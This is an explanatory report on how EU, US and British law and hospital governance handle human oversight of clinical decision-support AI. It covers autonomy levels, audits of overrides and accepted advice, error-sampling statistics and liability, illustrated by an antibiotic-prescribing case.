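These duties only partly deal with conflicting records. The hospital controls the pneumonia patient's allergy list, but an entry can be relevant and still be wrong. Another gap is time to review, which Article 26(2) does not mention, though "support" could reasonably include it. A provider cannot give doctors that time, even if it designs the override button well.

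Under Article 25, a hospital can also become a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that connects a general chatbot to its records and tells doctors to use it to choose antibiotics could take on a provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them. This duty covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment, so it does not require deployers to tell patients about software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

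### Which date applies?

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports. It postponed the high-risk rules to two different dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, instead of 2 August 2026
- **2 August 2028** for products under the laws listed in Annex I, instead of 2 August 2027.

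The MDR is one of the Annex I laws, so the later date applies to most decision support. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, names medical devices in its table of the new deadlines, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same two dates. However, Annex III includes systems for triaging patients in emergency care, so a hospital that buys one should plan for December 2027.

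Manufacturers and hospitals already have some duties. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of users' training and working conditions. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, but the Omnibus weakened this to a duty to take measures to support its development.

### Has reform of the device rules changed this?

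As of early December 2026, it had not, but reform could still remove many of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices before they take effect.

The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the MDR. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under the laws in Section B. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the device laws from Section A to Section B. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes this as a disruptive change but not deregulation, because the Commission could add AI requirements through the device laws instead.

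During the Omnibus negotiations, the European Parliament also wanted to put the AI requirements into the device laws, while the Council, which represents national governments, wanted both sets of rules to apply. The Council's position prevailed, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The Omnibus does let the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a device law already gives equivalent protection, but only through a further legal measure called a delegated act.

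The separate device reform is still going through Parliament. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee adopted a position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove duplicate AI requirements and have the Commission write rules for AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. A vote of the full Parliament was due between 14 and 17 December, followed by negotiations with the Council.

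Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the same move from Section A to Section B when Parliament considered it for the Omnibus. The campaign group argued that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful duties attached to it. This depends on what the Commission puts in their place. Patients would lose little if the new rules repeated Articles 14 and 26, but if those rules arrived years later, there could be a long period with neither the old duties nor the new rules in force.

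The proposed reform would also lower the risk class of some software, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). This matters for oversight because software that fell to class I would normally no longer need assessment by a notified body, and so would not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

Supporters of simplification can point to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service widely used in the US. It has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026 because, the company says, it cannot realistically meet its obligations under the AI Act, according to ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* (2026). If the service is useful, its withdrawal is a loss to European doctors and patients. But the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply in April, so the withdrawal is evidence only of the compliance costs that one company expected.

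### When does a score become a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions that a law authorises. If such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. The usual legal ground for using health data, that a patient's care requires it, isn't enough.

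The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 suggests that Article 22 of the GDPR could apply even when a doctor signs the order. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave a lender a score that predicted whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

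The medical parallel to *SCHUFA* is a clinician who routinely follows a score. Guidelines from EU data protection authorities similarly require more than a token gesture of human involvement: the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. But whether *SCHUFA* applies to clinical decision support is untested, and the situations differ in several ways.

The Court was partly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender could not have explained the score to the woman, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A hospital usually controls the patient's data, and the software company processes it on the hospital's behalf, so the patient can at least send her request for an explanation to one organisation. A doctor also has evidence beyond the score, such as how the patient looks and what she says.

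Frequent agreement with the software does not prove that a doctor relies on it too heavily. Like an override rate, an agreement rate does not show how she responds to wrong recommendations, which a court would need to know. Hospitals rarely have this information, so they could struggle to prove that her involvement was meaningful.

The legal risk is clearer when no clinician reviews the decision. Under selective review, software might discharge low-risk patients from follow-up and send only the others to a doctor. If no person reviews the low-risk group, those discharges are clearly solely automated decisions, and they could significantly affect a patient whose cancer the software missed.

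### The British position

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still use classification rules from an older EU directive, which have no equivalent of Rule 11. Much decision support therefore falls into class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance and register the product with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Northern Ireland follows the EU MDR.

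Under the MHRA's guidance on standalone software, decision support software counts as a medical device when it applies automated reasoning, even if it only does a simple dose calculation. Software that only provides reference information for a professional may fall outside the rules. This resembles the American distinction, but the British classification depends more on what the software does with the data than on whether a doctor can review its reasoning.

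The British government said in 2022 that it intended to raise the risk class of some software. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that the MHRA planned to adopt new rules on what manufacturers must do before a sale in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027. The rules include stricter requirements for technical documentation and controls on unsubstantiated claims about devices.

The MHRA launched a national commission in September 2025 to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers to test how its rules apply to their products. The MHRA recently reported on the programme's second phase and announced further schemes, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). None of these measures is yet equivalent to the human oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

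Two NHS standards, mandatory in England under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, come closest to dividing duties between provider and deployer. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 to organisations that deploy it, whether or not the software is a medical device. Manufacturers and deployers must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also keep a hazard log and produce a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

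For the pneumonia patient's software, one hazard would be a dose based on last week's kidney result. The manufacturer might list displaying the result's date as a control in its log. The hospital would have to consider in its own log whether its laboratory results reach the software in time. These entries are more concrete than a general duty to keep a human in charge, but neither standard sets the share of wrong doses that doctors must catch.

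### The antibiotic case under three sets of rules

Suppose the software is a language model that lists suitable antibiotics for the woman, shows its sources and leaves the choice to her doctor.

| | US | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely status | Non-Device CDS | Device of at least class IIa, and high-risk AI from August 2028 | Device, probably class I |
| Who assesses it before sale | No regulator | A notified body | The manufacturer |
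| Role of oversight | A condition of the exemption | A duty for developer and hospital | A possible safety control in each organisation's hazard log |

If the software recommended one drug instead of a list, its US status could change, but its EU status probably would not. If it ordered the drug without a doctor, the hospital would also need to satisfy the GDPR's conditions for automated decisions that use health data. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK GDPR's Article 22 with rules that refer to "meaningful human involvement". The *SCHUFA* ruling does not bind British courts, though they may consider it.

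Like the FDA's guidance, the EU and British rules do not specify which source the software should prefer when records conflict. However, software that hid her allergy entry would be difficult to defend under Article 14, because her doctor could not interpret the recommendation correctly or know there was a reason to override it.

### Does a duty to provide oversight make patients safer?

The most serious objection to Article 14 is that it requires the means of oversight but sets no test of whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) says that defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough, is an open challenge. Developing ways to test compliance would also be complex.

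Suppose software makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Doctors catch 10 of them but replace 15 correct recommendations with worse choices, so patients receive 25 wrong treatments instead of 20. Patients would have been better off without the doctors' review, even if the doctors had all five abilities in Article 14, with proper training and a working stop button.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, describes researcher Ben Green's proposal to move from human oversight to institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate a system before using it, and the public has a democratic say in its approval. A hospital would have to show that doctors and software work well together, rather than rely on each doctor to catch errors. It would still need a doctor who can stop a dangerous order immediately.

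Article 14 is still useful despite this objection. Doctors need a way to override the software, and hospitals need logs to investigate errors. The word "effectively" also lets regulators ask for more than a list of features. A notified body could ask the developer to test the software with clinicians, include some wrong recommendations, and report how many of these the clinicians caught and how many correct recommendations they wrongly overrode. The Act sets no pass mark for such a test, so regulators would still have to decide how much better doctors using the software must perform than the software alone or doctors alone.

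## How can a hospital govern these systems, and who answers for an error?

A hospital must decide what its software may do by itself before deciding how closely to supervise it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for this purpose. The last column of the table applies the scale to the pneumonia patient.

| Level | Name | What the antibiotic software might do |
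|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows her kidney results, her allergy entry and the old note about amoxicillin |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a drug and a dose, and the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fills in a complete order and waits for the doctor to approve it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Lowers the dose by itself if her kidney function falls, within limits the hospital has set |
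| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Chooses, changes and stops her antibiotics over several days as her condition changes |

The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2, where software starts to prepare orders that are ready to carry out. At A1 the doctor writes the order herself, so she has to think at least briefly about the drug and dose. At A2 she could release an order she has barely read. Liu and Liu therefore require her approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

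The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the software acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. A doctor may have set limits beforehand and may check the result later, but the patient may already have had the dose by then.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes Utah's agreement to let a company called August AI authorise refills of existing prescriptions for stable adults. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. At first, licensed prescribers will review each refill before it reaches the patient, and in later phases they will review refills only afterwards. This change in timing will move the software across the delegation boundary, from A2 to A3, even though its task stays the same.

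A level applies to one action in one workflow, so the antibiotic software could be at A1 for the choice of drug and at A3 for changes of dose. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argues that the limits should depend on how serious an action's consequences are and whether it is reversible. A doctor can't take back a first dose of penicillin but can raise a later dose that the software has lowered too far, though even a few hours of undertreatment could matter in a severe infection.

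The scale is a proposal, and it still needs independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system in the same way. A system whose orders go ahead unless the doctor cancels them within ten minutes belongs at A3, because silence isn't explicit approval. A system whose users approve every draft within two seconds is harder to classify, because its design is A2 but the approval is hardly informed.

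Liu and Liu say that researchers also need to measure the scale's feasibility, the work it creates and its effects on care. Their examples show how to classify a system but do not establish that delegated action is safe. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* presents a competing scale in which delegation starts at Level 3, and Festor, Habli and colleagues had already mapped levels of autonomy to clinical decision support in 2021.

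A hospital can still use the scale to write down which actions need a doctor's approval. Liu and Liu treat moving to greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

### Before the software goes live

A developer's test results may not hold in another hospital. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) cites an external study in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared the model, so its safe use depended on each hospital's governance. Before doctors relied on such a model, the silent local test described earlier would show how many cases it missed.

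The hospital should also test its staff with the software. An opinion article, Infobae's *IA en salud* (2026), proposes simulations that check whether clinicians notice errors and can keep caring for patients when the system fails. The simulations would also include correct recommendations, because rejecting good advice can cause harm.

The hospital then needs a written statement of what the software may do. Liu and Liu call this an automation scope of practice and pair it with a safety case that sets out the local evidence and the remaining risks. For the antibiotic software, the hospital might approve these rules:

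- It covers adults on general wards who are not critically ill.
- It calculates doses from the newest kidney result and gives no dose if that result is more than 24 hours old.
- A specialist's allergy test outranks an entry that names no reaction. Any other allergy conflict that could change the recommendation goes to the doctor.
- It ranks the drug in the hospital's own guideline first and shows the national alternative.
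- It defers whenever its confidence is below the threshold the hospital has set for that decision.

Each rule needs a named owner and a review date. The committee that sets antibiotic policy could own the choice of guideline, while the pharmacy could own the dosing rule. Without a review date, the software could keep following a guideline the hospital has stopped using.

### Finding alerts that have gone wrong

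Alerts can also go wrong after years of use. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system. The search covered about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted hospital staff between January and June 2023, but left out drug-interaction and drug-allergy alerts.

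The team first ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them and plotted the trends. It also sorted the alerts by hospital, department and type of user, to find problems that affected only one group. It then showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who discussed why each alert existed and why people dismissed it. When the panel could not explain an alert, the team interviewed the people who had built it and those who received it.

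Of the 1,500 alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of these had a steady trend and an average override rate of 95%. One reminded staff that nobody had verified a patient's allergies. It appeared 101,397 times, and staff overrode it 98% of the time, partly because doctors saw it before the nurse or pharmacist had finished checking the allergy list. The pneumonia patient's doctor needs this reminder, but she might dismiss it, assuming somebody else is about to check.

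The other three alerts had increased sharply. One warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides rose in April 2023, mostly at one site. The technical staff found no fault in its logic, but the interviews showed that the hospital had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. The alert had also started as a tool for infection-control staff, and the bedside nurses who now received it did not consider the task theirs. The team recommended sending it silently to infection-control staff only.

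The interviews were worthwhile because a dashboard would have shown the increase but not the reason for it. The evidence that the method improves care is much weaker. Al Wahsh and colleagues do not report how many alerts staff saw or overrode after the changes, and the panel judged the alerts from their purpose and trends without reviewing patients' records.

The study also found that a committee approved new alerts and expected a report within months of their introduction, but it was unclear which clinicians were responsible for an alert after that. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommend a permanent owner for each alert. This would be hard to manage for 1,500 alerts, so a hospital might start with the few that cause most of the interruptions.

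### Versions, logs and monitoring

Software may change within months of a hospital approving it. *Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control*, a trade article, recommends measuring performance at launch, logging the vendor's updates and reviewing routine tools every month. Tools that affect clinical decisions may need more frequent checks.

For the antibiotic software, the log should record the version of the model, its instructions, the hospital's rules, the guidelines and the drug database, because a change to any of these can alter the advice. The hospital can rerun a fixed set of test cases after each update, but it should compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version was right in 180 of 200 cases and the new one is right in 182. The new version may have corrected 11 old errors and introduced 9 new ones. If all nine involve patients with failing kidneys, the update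 is dangerous despite the better total.

The record of each recommendation should also include what the screen displayed. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the doctor ignored a warning or never saw one.

Hospitals should monitor patients' health as well as the model's accuracy. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement distinguishes the two and notes that linking predictions to later clinical events takes a lot of resources. Many hospitals may not even monitor accuracy. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most radiology AI systems in use lack robust performance monitoring.

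Yesil (2026) makes a stronger claim in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, writing that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". The article cites a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight, but it does not name the review, so the claim is hard to check. The conclusion also goes beyond the finding, because a study may describe how a team built and introduced a system without describing how the hospital ran it afterwards. In the national survey described earlier, most US hospitals with predictive models said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. These answers make a complete absence of oversight unlikely, although monitoring a model is not the same as having clinicians oversee it.

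The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up formal governance, assess risk and bias, train staff, monitor quality after launch and report safety incidents confidentially. It is voluntary, and a hospital still has to decide how many cases to check and which results would make it stop using a system.

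### Who can switch it off?

If the link to the laboratory fails at 2 a.m., the antibiotic software may continue to calculate doses from old results. The pharmacist on duty should be able to suspend the software without waiting for a committee or the vendor. Staff also need a way to prescribe without it, and the system's owner should restart it only after testing the repair.

Liu and Liu also propose partial suspension, either by withholding single actions or by moving the software to a lower level. If the laboratory link is down, for example, the hospital could stop automatic dose changes but let the software keep displaying the guideline. The screen has to show clearly what has stopped, or a doctor may assume the dose is still under review.

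### What an audit of overrides would miss

A hospital has to review accepted advice as well as overrides, as the earlier comparison of two clinicians with the same override rate showed. Auditing only overrides can also hide a change over time.

Suppose the antibiotic software makes 1,000 recommendations a month and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares its first month with a month one year later, when doctors have come to trust it.

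| | First month | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 70 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 30 | 70 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 30 | 10 |
| Correct recommendations followed | 870 | 890 |
| Total overrides | 100 | 40 |
| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 70% | 75% |

Doctors now follow more than twice as many wrong recommendations, but a hospital that audited only overrides could mistake its results for progress. It would find fewer overrides, a slightly larger share of them appropriate, and fewer wrong recommendations among them. A random sample of 200 accepted recommendations would contain about 7 errors in the first month and about 15 a year later, an increase that should lead the hospital to investigate.

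The Mayo study had the same limitation. Because it excluded alerts that staff had acted on, it could identify ignored alerts but not wrong ones that staff had followed.

### How much does a clean sample prove?

If reviewers check 200 accepted recommendations and find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. Suppose it is 1.5%. Each recommendation then has a 98.5% chance of being right, and the chance that all 200 are right is:

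0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the true error rate were 1.5%, a sample of 200 cases would contain no errors about 5% of the time. A higher rate would produce an error-free sample less often, so 1.5% is the 95% upper bound when 200 cases contain no errors. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of the bound, which is about 6% for 50 error-free cases and about 0.3% for 1,000.

If doctors accept 900 recommendations a month, an error rate of 1.5% would mean about 13 wrong ones. The 1.5% upper bound holds only if the sample is random and reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only 80% of errors, the bound rises to about 1.9%.

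A sample with no errors can still be weak evidence about a small group of patients. If only 10 of the 200 had conflicting allergy records, the upper bound on the error rate for that group is 26%. The hospital should therefore draw extra cases from groups in which an error is likely or especially harmful. It must then weight each group by its actual share of recommendations when calculating the overall error rate, or the added difficult cases will make the software look worse than it is.

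A plan for one quarter might include:

- 200 accepted recommendations chosen at random
- 100 more accepted recommendations for patients with an allergy conflict or rapidly changing kidney function
- 100 overrides
- 50 deferred cases, to check how long the patient waited and what the doctor decided
- 50 whole charts in which the software reported no conflict.

At ten minutes each, these 500 reviews would take about 83 hours. A small hospital might have to spread them over a year, which means it would notice problems later. Reviewers should decide which treatment was right before they learn what the software recommended and what the doctor did, because knowing either could influence them. Two people should also independently review some of the same cases to see how often they disagree.

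If a reviewer finds an error that could seriously harm someone, the hospital should act on it immediately instead of waiting for the quarter's results.

### Who is legally responsible?

In the US and Britain, a patient who sues a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below the professional standard and caused the injury. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence and may also be at fault for running an unsafe system. A manufacturer may be liable for a defective product. These principles are well established, but courts have decided few cases about AI advice. The table lists arguments a patient's lawyer might make, any of which a court might reject.

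| What happened | Against the doctor | Against the hospital | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed advice to give amoxicillin, and the software had hidden the allergy entry | She could have asked the patient about allergies | It approved software that hides conflicts | The display left out a fact she needed |
| She followed a dose based on last week's kidney result after the laboratory link failed | The date of the result was on the screen | Nobody noticed that the link had failed | The software used an old result without a warning |
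| She overrode a correct warning to reduce the dose | She saw the warning and had no good reason to reject it | It knew that doctors dismissed nearly all such warnings and did nothing | Usually weak, because the advice was right |

More than one party can be responsible for the same injury. A contract between the hospital and the developer may settle which of them pays in the end, but it normally doesn't prevent the patient from suing either one.

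A doctor may feel more exposed to blame when she overrides the software's advice than when she follows it. If she rejects a correct warning, the log is proof that she saw it, whereas if she follows a wrong recommendation, she can at least say that the hospital's own software suggested it. That would not excuse her if a competent doctor would have noticed the error, but the fear of being sued could still make doctors defer to software too readily. A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording good reasons for overrides and not treating every override as a failure.

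The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims against developers easier. It explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Cognizant points out that a company that builds AI into a medical device or a patient app can count as a manufacturer. Claims against doctors and hospitals for poor care still depend on each country's law.

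Other proposals remain arguments about what the law should be. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) argues that it is increasingly inappropriate to hold the physician solely liable. In October 2026, the American Medical Association released a non-binding framework for AI that performs clinical functions. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). In Britain, the MHRA has accepted recommendations that include stronger accountability, but this does not immediately change the law (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026).

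The American Medical Association's test leads to a sensible result in the case of the failed laboratory link. The hospital should bear much of the responsibility because it controlled the link and could have monitored it. The doctor's share would depend on how clearly the screen showed the date and whether she had time to read it.

### Whom does the public blame?

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, a 2026 paper by Choi, Kim and colleagues, reports two experiments with 299 and 602 participants. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. According to the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when an adverse event involved AI than when it involved only a human physician. These reactions were weaker when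 the physician appeared to work actively with the AI instead of simply relying on it.

The findings concern what people say they would do, and many patients who consider legal action never sue. The findings also don't show who is legally liable or whether the care was safer. A hospital could respond by making its doctors' review more thorough, or by making it more visible to patients without improving it. Either change might reduce complaints, but only a more thorough review would be likely to catch more errors.

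### Does the reviewer take the blame without having control?

Critics of human oversight argue that clinicians who approve an AI system's decisions may be blamed for errors they had no real chance of preventing. Today Headline's *AI's perceived burden hinders health care adoption, study finds* reports on a white paper that warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", bearing all the legal responsibility even when the AI is flawed. The University of York produced the white paper with the MPS Foundation and researchers in Bradford. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, set up the foundation, so the foundation is not neutral, but that does not invalidate the concern.

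Whether the criticism is fair depends on working conditions. According to Infobae, a clinician needs information, time, authority and alternatives to have a real final say. Suppose a doctor has one hour to approve 60 draft orders, and each takes three minutes to check properly. She can properly check only 20. If one of the other 40 harms a patient, the hospital's staffing contributed to the error, even though her name is on the approval.

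On the other hand, the pneumonia patient's doctor has real control over whether the patient receives a penicillin if she can see the allergy entry and has time to ask one question. If she had no responsibility, she would have one less reason to ask. The public-blame experiments do not settle this, because they measured reactions to hospitals, not how blame shifts between a hospital and its doctors.

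A hospital can gather better evidence by testing many of its doctors on the same planted error in a simulation. If 18 of 20 miss it under normal working conditions, it would be unreasonable to call the next doctor who misses it unusually careless, and the hospital should change the display or the workload. There is more reason to question a doctor who misses an error that 18 of 20 catch. A court might not follow this reasoning, but the hospital would at least know about the problem before a patient was hurt.

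Where review is only a formality, another option is to remove it openly. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) argues for letting AI act alone on a defined subset of cases. This would move those cases from A2 to A3 on the autonomy scale. The hospital that chose the cases and limits should then answer for them, and the doctor would have more time for the other cases. Delegation would be a poor choice for the pneumonia patient's allergy, because the doctor can ask her what happened.
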